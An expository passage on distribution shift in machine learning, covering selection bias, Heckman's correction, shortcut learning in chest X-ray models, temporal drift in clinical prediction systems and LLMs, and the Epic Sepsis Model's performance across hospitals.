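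This happens because a non-carrier needs some other reason to get a test, and in half the cases that reason is the disease. *Towards Characterising Bayesian Network Models under Selection* (2018) calls this effect Berkson's paradox or explaining away. The formula for δ gives the same numbers. For carriers, δ is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so their odds of disease stay at 1 to 9. For non-carriers, δ is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises their odds from 1 to 9 to even.

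Treating this as covariate shift makes the estimate worse. An analyst who sees that doctors tested 90% of carriers and 18% of non-carriers might weight each tested person by the inverse of their group's testing rate. The true frequency of the disease is 10%, but this weighting raises the estimate from 28%, the raw figure among tested people, to 42%.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the error. The same counts of tested people (180, 1,620, 720 and 720) would come from a second population in which the marker actually protects against the disease. In that population, 10% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers have the disease, and doctors test 90% of carriers and 18% of non-carriers, whether or not they have it. Telling the two populations apart requires information about untested people, but not much. About 1% of untested non-carriers have the disease in the first population and 50%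 in the second, so testing a few dozen of them at random would be enough.

### Heckman's correction

Economists usually assume that selection depends on the outcome even after they account for X. In a standard example, a survey records wages only for people who work, but the wage someone could earn affects whether they work. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats this as a missing-variable problem and applies its solution to women's labour supply.

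The method uses two equations. The outcome is Y = βX + ε, and a case enters the data if γW + u is above zero, where W holds the variables that affect selection and u is a standard normal error. The probability of selection is then Φ(γW), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is also normal, with standard deviation σ, and has correlation ρ with u, the average outcome among selected cases is

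E[Y | X, W, S=1] = βX + ρσ · φ(γW)/Φ(γW)

where φ is the normal density. An ordinary regression leaves out the last term. Heckman's procedure first estimates γ from who entered the data and who did not, then calculates φ/Φ for each selected case and adds it to the regression as another variable.

The size of the missing term depends on how strict the selection was. With ρ = 0.5, it is 0.40σ in a group where half the people enter the data, and only 0.03σ in a group where 98% do. In a regression that omits the term, part of this difference would wrongly appear as an effect of whatever distinguishes the groups.

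The correction uses outside knowledge by assuming normal errors and, preferably, including a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. For example, distance from a clinic might affect who gets tested but not who is ill. Without such a variable, the correction depends on the exact shape of the normal curve, which the data can hardly confirm. As Zadrozny notes, the procedure applies only to linear regression, so it does not transfer directly to a classifier for X-rays.

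### Selective labels

In medicine, the outcome is often known only if a doctor ordered a test. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the "selective labels" problem in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with small loans. If a loan officer approved an application that the model would have rejected, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but if the officer rejected one that the model would have approved, there is no repayment record to check.

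In the marker example, doctors tested 3,240 of 10,000 people. A model with 90% accuracy on those tested could have an accuracy anywhere between 29% and 97% in the whole population, because it could be right about none or all of the other 6,760.

Comparing a model with the people it might replace is somewhat easier. When the officer and the model would both reject an applicant, their decisions have the same consequences, so the unknown outcome does not affect the comparison. The uncertainty comes only from applicants whom the officer rejected and the model would accept. In each of these cases, either the officer or the model is wrong. If such applicants make up 10% of the total and both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a 20-point range. D'Amour takes this bound from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also show that a randomized trial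 can remove the uncertainty. In the trial, people make the final decisions in both arms but see a model's advice in only one. Randomization gives both arms the same share of people who would repay, so an arm that wrongly rejects more of them must accept fewer, and repayment records show how many it accepted.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) encountered this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a study of testing for heart attack. Their data cover 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict test results from the information on record when the doctor decided whether to test. The doctor also had information that the model lacked, such as the patient's appearance and the electrocardiogram (ECG).

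For a subset of patients with ECG recordings, adding the recordings lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients and for every untested patient at highest risk. So doctors had often left a patient untested for a good reason that was missing from the data. A model trained on tested patients tends to overestimate the risk of untested ones, as in the marker example.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened to untested patients after their visit, instead of filling in the missing test results with predictions. They could do this because deaths and later heart problems are recorded whether or not a patient was tested. The model had overestimated the risk of the untested patients it rated as high-risk, but in the 30 days after their visit these patients still had serious cardiac events at rates well above the thresholds in clinical guidelines, and a third of these events led to death.

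The researchers also compared patients across shifts, because some shifts of staff test more than others and patients do not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most had a mortality 2.5 percentage points lower over the next year, a reduction of 32%. Testing more patients made no significant difference on average. The comparison depends on patients being alike across shifts, which the researchers checked for recorded characteristics but could only partly check for others. Still, it provides evidence about similar people who differ in whether they got a test, which data on tested patients alone could not provide.

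### Shortcuts from pooled sources

Developers often combine data from several sources to get a larger and more varied dataset. If the sources contribute different proportions of sick people, the probability that an image enters the dataset depends jointly on its source and on whether the patient is sick. Any trace of the source in the image then becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the disease even if it has no medical meaning.

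Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which are used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from written reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

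A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score can exceed both because the AUROC measures how often a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so identifying the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. In another 25% or so, both patients are from the same hospital, and a model that uses only the hospital would rank about half of them correctly. Such a model should therefore score about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, and the one Zech and colleagues tested scored 0.861.

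A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai ones. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Restricting the data to one hospital would not have solved the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable scans made on the wards from those made in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward scans but 32.8% of the emergency ones. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through images.

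To check that the difference in prevalence was responsible, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but its division between the hospitals varied:

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC on both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
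| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap between the two scores almost disappeared when prevalence was equal. The more prevalence differed between the hospitals, the higher the model scored on the pooled test. It is less certain that the model also became worse elsewhere, because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error in the last column are about 9 points. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the best score in Indiana, 0.815, against 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for NIH alone. Pooling may have both improved the model and greatly inflated its test score.

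During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. They rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 negative NIH images and 408 positive images that others had gathered from publications and websites. Their networks did well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

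In one pair of images, the researchers swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Simpler networks showed the same loss of performance. The loss also appeared when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a change in the meaning of the label is unlikely to explain it.

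Importance weights cannot correct this selection because the data contain no NIH patients with COVID-19, which leaves the weight for such a patient undefined. Methods that force a network to ignore the source also fail, because ignoring the source would mean ignoring the label. The same problem would arise if a military developer photographed friendly vehicles at a base and took the scarce images of enemy vehicles from the internet.

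Testing on data from elsewhere catches some shortcuts but not all. The Valencia images came from one region, yet networks trained on them also did badly on the other dataset, perhaps because the negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several. Other shortcuts work in both datasets. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, and both features can be associated with COVID-19 status. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

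The practical harm was probably small. An article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, possibly just for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

Better curation seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If such a model can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, from the same collection that supplied the positive Valencia images. Its images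 may therefore be sound on their own but misleading when combined with negatives from elsewhere. The method also covers only the properties its models respond to, so a scanner's text labels would need a separate check.

### Selection in driving logs

A driving log is a selected sample because the cars drive only in some places and save only some of their data. Suppose a company's cars drive mostly on weekdays, near its offices and in fair weather. If the log records route, time and weather, and every combination occurs occasionally, this is selection on the inputs, and engineers can reweight the log using traffic counts and weather statistics. Coarse labels can still bias the results. If drivers go out in drizzle but not in downpours, clips labelled "rain" show milder rain than the cars will encounter in service, so the detector's measured accuracy in "rain" will be too high. Events too rare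 to appear in the test miles are a separate problem.

Video takes up so much space that a developer may keep only certain clips, such as those with heavy rain or hard braking. Suppose that out of 100,000 clips, 5,000 show heavy rain and the other 95,000 are dry. The driver brakes hard in 2% of the rainy clips and 1% of the dry ones. The log will then contain 5,000 rainy clips, of which 100 show hard braking, and 950 dry clips, all of which show hard braking. A model trained on this log would learn to associate dry roads with hard braking. This is the marker example with a stricter rule. Here, counting the discarded clips would be enough to recover the true rates, since every discarded clip was dry and had no hard braking.

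A rule that depends on the system's own output is more dangerous, because it can hide the system's mistakes. Suppose a car keeps a clip if its detector reports a pedestrian or the driver brakes hard. Of 10,000 clips that contain a pedestrian, the detector catches 9,500 and misses 500, and the driver brakes hard in a tenth of each group. The log then contains all 9,500 successes but only 50 of the misses. Even with perfect labels, the sensitivity calculated from the log would be 99.5%, when the true figure is 95%. Retraining on the log would also suffer, because 450 of the 500 misses, the most useful examples, are gone.

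Driving has an advantage over medicine here because the recording rule is software, and the developer knows exactly what it does. If the car also keeps a random 1% of all other clips, every clip has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and weighting each clip by the inverse of that chance gives an estimate that is correct on average. The estimate would be rough, since the log would contain only four or five of the 450 lost misses, each with a weight of 100. Keeping 10% would raise that to about 45 clips, each with a weight of 10, but the randomly kept clips would take up ten times the storage.

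## Temporal drift: when the world moves on after training

Even if a developer corrects every selection bias, the training data still come only from the past. Temporal drift is distribution shift that occurs over time at one place of use. The model stays the same while the patients, instruments, treatments and records around it change. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* warns that this drift is easy to ignore with electronic health records, where patient populations and clinical practices change.

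### Gradual, sudden and recurring drift

Gradual drift is a series of small changes. A town's population ages, a new treatment spreads from one department to the next, and nurses change what they write down. Changes in documentation matter even if the patients stay the same, because a missing value often carries information. Suppose doctors measure lactate mainly in patients who worry them, so that only 2% of patients without a lactate value become septic. A model will learn to treat a missing value as a sign of low risk. Later the laboratory gets busier, and half of the missing values belong to patients whose results are late and whose risk is 10%. The average risk of a patient without a value is now 6%, which is a concept shift.

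Sudden drift happens on a particular date. In October 2015, American hospitals switched from the diagnosis codes of ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, to those of ICD-10. Several codes beginning with E replaced code 250, for diabetes. A model that looks for code 250 will miss every newly diagnosed diabetic. Translation tables fix much of this, but many codes have no exact counterpart. A new laboratory analyser can cause sudden drift too. If it reads lactate 0.3 mmol/L higher than the old one, a patient who would have measured 1.8 crosses a threshold of 2 without being any sicker.

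In recurring drift, conditions change and later return. Influenza fills hospitals with feverish patients every winter, so a fever is weaker evidence of sepsis in January than in July. If a developer trains and tests a sepsis alarm on records from April to September, the held-out test can't show how the alarm performs in winter, because its cases come from the same months as the training data. Roads change gradually as electric scooters spread over several years, suddenly when a new speed limit takes effect, and recurrently when snow returns each winter.

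These terms describe when a drift happens but not what form it takes. COVID-19 combined all three patterns, with a sudden start, repeated waves and a gradual spread of immunity. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, reports that the pandemic forced the shutdown of a widely used sepsis alarm, which could not adapt to changing patient demographics. Treatment then changed the outcomes of COVID-19 itself. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the hypothetical example of a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines existed. After widespread vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk.

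### Why more history can hurt

Under the i.i.d. assumption, old cases are as useful as new ones, so a developer should use them all. With drift, each additional year of records brings in cases that resemble today's less. Suppose a developer trains on the n most recent cases. Let d be the complexity of the class of models (its VC dimension) and Δ the most that the distribution can change from one case to the next. The error beyond that of the best model in the class then behaves like

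√(d/n) + nΔ

with constants dropped. The first term is the statistical error. Like Hoeffding's margin, it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, and it is larger for complex classes because they contain more models that fit the data by luck.

The second term is the drift error. Δ is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A case from k steps ago comes from a distribution that differs from today's by at most kΔ. The average difference over a window of n cases is at most about nΔ/2, and the formula omits the factor of 1/2.

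Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

n = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, this is about 13,600 cases.

| Most recent cases used | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 50,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

A developer who uses 100,000 cases does slightly worse here than one who uses only the latest 1,000.

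At a hospital that records 100 patients a day, this Δ corresponds to a change of up to 3.7 percentage points a year, and the best window covers about four and a half months. A hospital with 10 patients a day and the same yearly change has a Δ ten times as large. Its best window contains about 2,900 cases but reaches back almost ten months, and its error is 0.09. So smaller hospitals must use older data and still get worse models.

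The formula assumes the worst case, that the distribution keeps moving away from where it was. After a single sudden change, old data may still be worth keeping. Suppose a new analyser shifts the distribution once by 0.05, and the hospital has 98,000 cases from before the change and 2,000 from after it. By the same reasoning, the error is 0.071 with the new cases alone and 0.059 with all 100,000. If the shift had been 0.20, the error with all the cases would be 0.206, and the developer would do better to discard the old ones.

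The theory dates from the early 1990s, when Helmbold and Long studied drifting concepts (1991) and Bartlett published *Learning with a slowly changing distribution* (1992). In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), Mazzetto and Upfal credit Long with completing this line of work in 1998 by showing that an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) is achievable. The formula gives this rate at the best window, and the rate is the best possible in general. In *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012), Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced total variation with the discrepancy, a finer measure that counts only changes that affect the loss of some model in the class, much like the divergence term of Ben-David and colleagues.

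To choose a window with these results, a developer needs an upper limit on Δ, which no hospital knows. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) removes this requirement for drift in the correct answers, and allows the rate of change to vary arbitrarily. Mazzetto and Upfal remove it for drifting distributions more generally. Their algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window, comparing the last n cases with the last 2n at each step. If every model in the class has nearly the same average loss on both, the algorithm accepts the longer window. A large difference means substantial drift has occurred, so it stops. With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses a similar search to estimate how common each category in a set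 is.

The constants in these guarantees are large. Mazzetto and Upfal's proof multiplies the statistical error by 21, so it supports the method more than any particular error figure. The guarantees also still require cases to be independent, and relax only the assumption that they are identically distributed. A window of recent cases works poorly when drift recurs. In January, the most useful records may be those from last January, but a window that stops at the first large change will never reach them.

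### Four clinical systems after deployment

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) measured drift in four hospital systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the models or altered their inputs or thresholds during this time, so any change in performance had to come from their surroundings. System A, the largest, made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients, and System D, the smallest, made 68,000 for about 55,000.

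The table gives three values for each measure: at validation before deployment, in the first six months of use, and from then on.

| System and what it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
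| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In its first six months, System A ranked patients almost as well as it had at validation, and the confidence intervals for its AUROC overlap (0.81 to 0.83 at validation, 0.79 to 0.82 afterwards). But its calibration slope fell enough that the intervals no longer overlap (0.97 to 1.05, then 0.82 to 0.94), and a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed this.

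If the slope and intercept in System A's later figures come from a single regression, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. Any fixed threshold for calling the ward team would then select different patients from those the hospital intended.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before discrimination, the ability to rank patients. This fits Systems A and B well but fits System D poorly, because System D's AUROC fell the most of the four while its calibration slope stayed closest to 1. In System D's first six months, the intervals for both measures still overlapped with those from validation, so the data do not show which declined first.

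He then looked for indicators that were associated with the calibration slope. The entries below are standardised regression coefficients, so a value of −0.42 means that when the indicator was one standard deviation higher, the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
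| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs and late data tracked the decline much better than demographics. All four coefficients for missing inputs are distinguishable from zero, but none of the four for demographics is. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms staff had not yet completed. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis leaving out each system in turn, the indicators of data flow explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, compared with 5% to 7% for the population indicators.

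A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, but outcomes take one to three days to arrive for System A, up to two weeks for System B and up to eight weeks for System C. Missing inputs could therefore serve as an early warning, and Kopanitsa reports that they rose before or alongside the loss of calibration.

All four systems in Kopanitsa's study belong to one organisation, and he anonymised them, so outsiders cannot check what changed on the wards. The results are associations. A new records system, for instance, could delay data and also change how doctors record the outcome, in which case the delay would accompany the loss of calibration without causing it. Each system also contributes only about two dozen monthly observations. Over such a short series, almost any two steady trends will correlate, though his pooled analysis does include a term for time. Kopanitsa calls the work a conceptual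 and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation of particular systems.

Some of the first drop may come from a difference in the data rather than from drift. Validation used historical records, which can contain results that arrived too late for a live prediction, while the live systems had only what was available at the time. This difference would appear on the first day of use, so it cannot easily explain why all four systems kept getting worse after the sixth month.

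### Whether decay is the rule

*The clinician and dataset shift in artificial intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) calls dataset shift in medicine "the rule rather than the exception" (quoted by Kopanitsa) and attributes it to changes in care delivery, clinical incentives and documentation. Even if shift is this common, models may not usually get worse, because a shift need not do harm, as the covariance formula showed.

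*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models become less accurate as they age. The researchers combined four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets and simulated 20,000 deployments with random dates. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later date, up to several years ahead. The researchers divided its squared error on that date by its error at the time of training. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and required every model to start with good accuracy (an R² between 0.7 and 0.9). The error grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

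Some models decayed slowly, some worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, and some kept a steady median error while their errors became more variable. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. Other models remained stable for years even though the data drifted or changed strongly with the seasons.

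Vela and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone cannot explain. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the distribution of the cases it receives, so a lasting rise in error means that this distribution has changed in some way, even if a plot of the outcome looks steady. The initial error may also have been unusually low, because test cases from just after the training period resemble the last training cases, just as neighbouring seafloor measurements resembled each other. This advantage fades with time even if nothing drifts. The experiment does show that visible drift is a poor guide to which models will fail.

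The 91% figure is also weak evidence about medicine. Fifteen of the 32 datasets record flight delays at American airports, eleven record share prices and two record the weather in Basel. Only four come from a hospital, and those record waiting times for examinations, not diagnoses. The figure is the share of pairs that got worse, regardless of how much.

In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) describe decay over time as a risk that is neither universal nor inevitable. They point out that the 91% figure does not estimate the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and they recommend investigating the cause of a decline before retraining.

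Kopanitsa's four systems all declined, which is closer to the evidence a hospital needs, but four is a small sample. If only half of all clinical systems declined, four chosen at random would all decline one time in 16. The four also shared an organisation, and perhaps the same changes to its records, so they are weaker evidence than four independent cases. Together, these studies justify expecting shift in any long-running clinical system and treating a loss of accuracy as likely enough to check for, but they do not support a standard rate of decay or a standard expiry date for models.

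### Whether large language models escape

Temporal drift can affect even large language models, which learn from text spanning decades and many fields, because medical advice itself changes. When a guideline reverses a recommendation, the correct answer to the same question changes too. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test from such reversals. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and used a language model to write 721 multiple-choice questions on points where two versions differ. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

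GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. GPT-4.1 scored about the same, and smaller models mostly did worse. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores may be out of date.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that new guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones, which other documents have cited for years. If so, the stated cutoff makes a model seem more up to date than it is. This resembles the problem of an overlong window, in which a large amount of old text outweighs a small amount of recent text.

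The models also had trouble matching recommendations to the periods when they applied. When asked for an older guideline's recommendation, they were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when asked for a current one. The researchers then asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline at that time. A model answering correctly would change its answer once, in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases and gave an inconsistent series of answers in 78%.

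Search tools that can find the current guideline had mixed results. One set of tools raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points on current guidelines and 14.1 points on historical ones, while another lowered its accuracy on current guidelines by 3.2 points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but answered incorrectly, apparently because a web search had also returned conflicting documents.

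Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined drift in training text. Three large collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, changed steadily in length, grammar, topic and meaning. Some of the change came from how the text was gathered. In 2017 the crawler behind all three collections widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The researchers trained a separate small language model on each year of text and tested it on every other year. The gap in loss between each model and one trained on the test year grew with the number of years between training and test text. It grew faster when models had to predict later text, as deployed models always must, than when they had to predict earlier text.

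They also scored 19 open models on 12 collections of dated tasks, several of them biomedical. Predicting each year's score from the previous year's alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all earlier scores. GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent material in a test of scientific citations but better in a test of questions about the news. A hospital that relies on an old test result may therefore either overestimate or underestimate its model's current performance.

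Models trained only on the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts better than models trained on the full history, but they had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. The evidence for using recent data was stronger when the number of examples was fixed. In a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, training on examples from the latest year, instead of the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average. The window formula predicts such a gain because, with n fixed, newer examples reduce the drift error without changing the statistical error.

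## Spatial shift: moving a system to a new hospital or city

Spatial shift is distribution shift caused by using a system in a place, or with equipment, that its data did not come from. A move can change the patients, the machines and the meaning of the outcome on the first day, whereas with temporal drift staff often have months to notice a problem.

| What differs between sites | Example | Usual form of shift |
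|---|---|---|
| Patients | One hospital treats mostly injuries, another mostly organ transplants | Covariate |
| Frequency of the disease | 2% of patients become septic at one hospital and 7% at another | Label |
| Scanners and tissue stains | A laboratory's slides are a deeper purple | Covariate |
| Ordering habits | One hospital measures lactate in everyone, another only in worrying cases | Concept |
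| Definition of the outcome | One hospital counts sepsis from billing codes, another from organ damage | Concept |
| Road layout and scenery | Lanes are narrower and the trees are palms | Covariate |
| Mix of road users | Motorcycles are ten times as common | Label |
| Traffic rules | Cars keep to the left | Concept |
| Driver behaviour | Drivers rarely let a merging car in | Concept |

The last column gives only the usual type of shift. A new stain causes a covariate shift because a pathologist can still recognise a tumour when the colour changes. A blood analyser that reads high, like the one in the section on temporal drift, causes a concept shift. Road signs can cause either type. A stop sign in an unfamiliar design is a covariate shift because it still means stop, but a familiar sign that imposes a different duty abroad is a concept shift.

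Tissue slides allow a fairly controlled test of new equipment, because the question is the same at every hospital and most of what changes is the look of the slides. Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, is part of WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. A model must decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour, and developers test it on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation on Camelyon17 between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one, so the best model at the training hospitals may not be the best at the next hospital.

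### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

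The alarm performed poorly in external tests. Wong, Otles and others (2021) found that it caught 33% of septic patients at the usual threshold, and that 12% of its alarms were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures and adds results from two public emergency departments in Houston, which had 145,885 visits in 2023. At the threshold Epic recommended, the alarm fired during 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a positive predictive value of 7.6%.

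The alarm's reported sensitivity of 14.7% is somewhat generous, because the calculation treats as non-septic another 1,703 patients who had an alarm and became septic outside the six-hour window. The alarm gave timely warning for about 10% of all 5,433 septic patients. The figures look much better over the whole hospital stay, with a sensitivity of 41.5% and a PPV of 31.4%, but half of the septic patients who had an alarm got it only after sepsis had begun.

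Ostermayer and colleagues describe these results as slightly worse than those in Epic's own published analysis, and they suggest two reasons. First, Epic developed the model with a definition of sepsis that relied on lactic acid values, while the Houston team used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires signs of infection and worsening organ function. This difference in definition is a concept shift. Second, the Houston patients were mostly Hispanic (59%) or Black (26%) and had lower incomes, so they probably differed from the patients whose data Epic had used. The second reason is a conjecture, because the team did not compare the alarm's performance between groups.

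Wong and colleagues add a third possible reason, the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm that responds to the order can score well in a test without giving the doctor new information. The alarm also depends on how readily doctors prescribe antibiotics, which varies between hospitals.

### Version 2 at four health systems

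Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees instead of a logistic regression. Hospitals can update its parameters using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation. All four had tuned the model beforehand. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score threshold at each one that identified 60% of septic patients.

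| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who became septic | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Septic cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

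Epic's own AUROC values from three sites were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results agree reasonably well with the developer's. Version 1 scored the same patients without triggering alarms and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, and a difference in patients cannot explain the gain. Part of it may still be artificial, because version 2's alarms can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.

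MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but its PPV, the share of alarms that are correct, is lower than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. An alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.60/0.04, or 15, at MetroHealth and by 0.60/0.12, or 5, in Oregon. But the odds before an alarm are so much lower at MetroHealth that they are still lower after one.

The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is not yet available. For this reason, 9.8% of septic patients at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan had no usable score. If they are counted as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of septic patients in the table catches about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The same model can therefore help fewer patients at a hospital that takes longer to draw and process blood.

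### Why a threshold does not travel

If the two hospitals swapped thresholds, each would lose the balance it had chosen between missed cases and false alarms. At Michigan, 60% of septic patients scored 14 or more, so fewer than 60% would reach Emory's threshold of 37, and the alarm would miss more of them. Emory would catch more septic patients with Michigan's threshold of 14, but its nurses would get many more false alarms.

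Differences in how common sepsis is cannot explain why the thresholds range from 14 to 37. Label shift alone leaves sensitivity unchanged, so with one fixed model, the same threshold would catch 60% of septic patients at every site. Septic patients must therefore receive different scores at different sites, either because the patients differ or because the four systems were no longer running exactly the same model after tuning. Either way, a hospital that copies another site's threshold may catch a different share of its septic patients.

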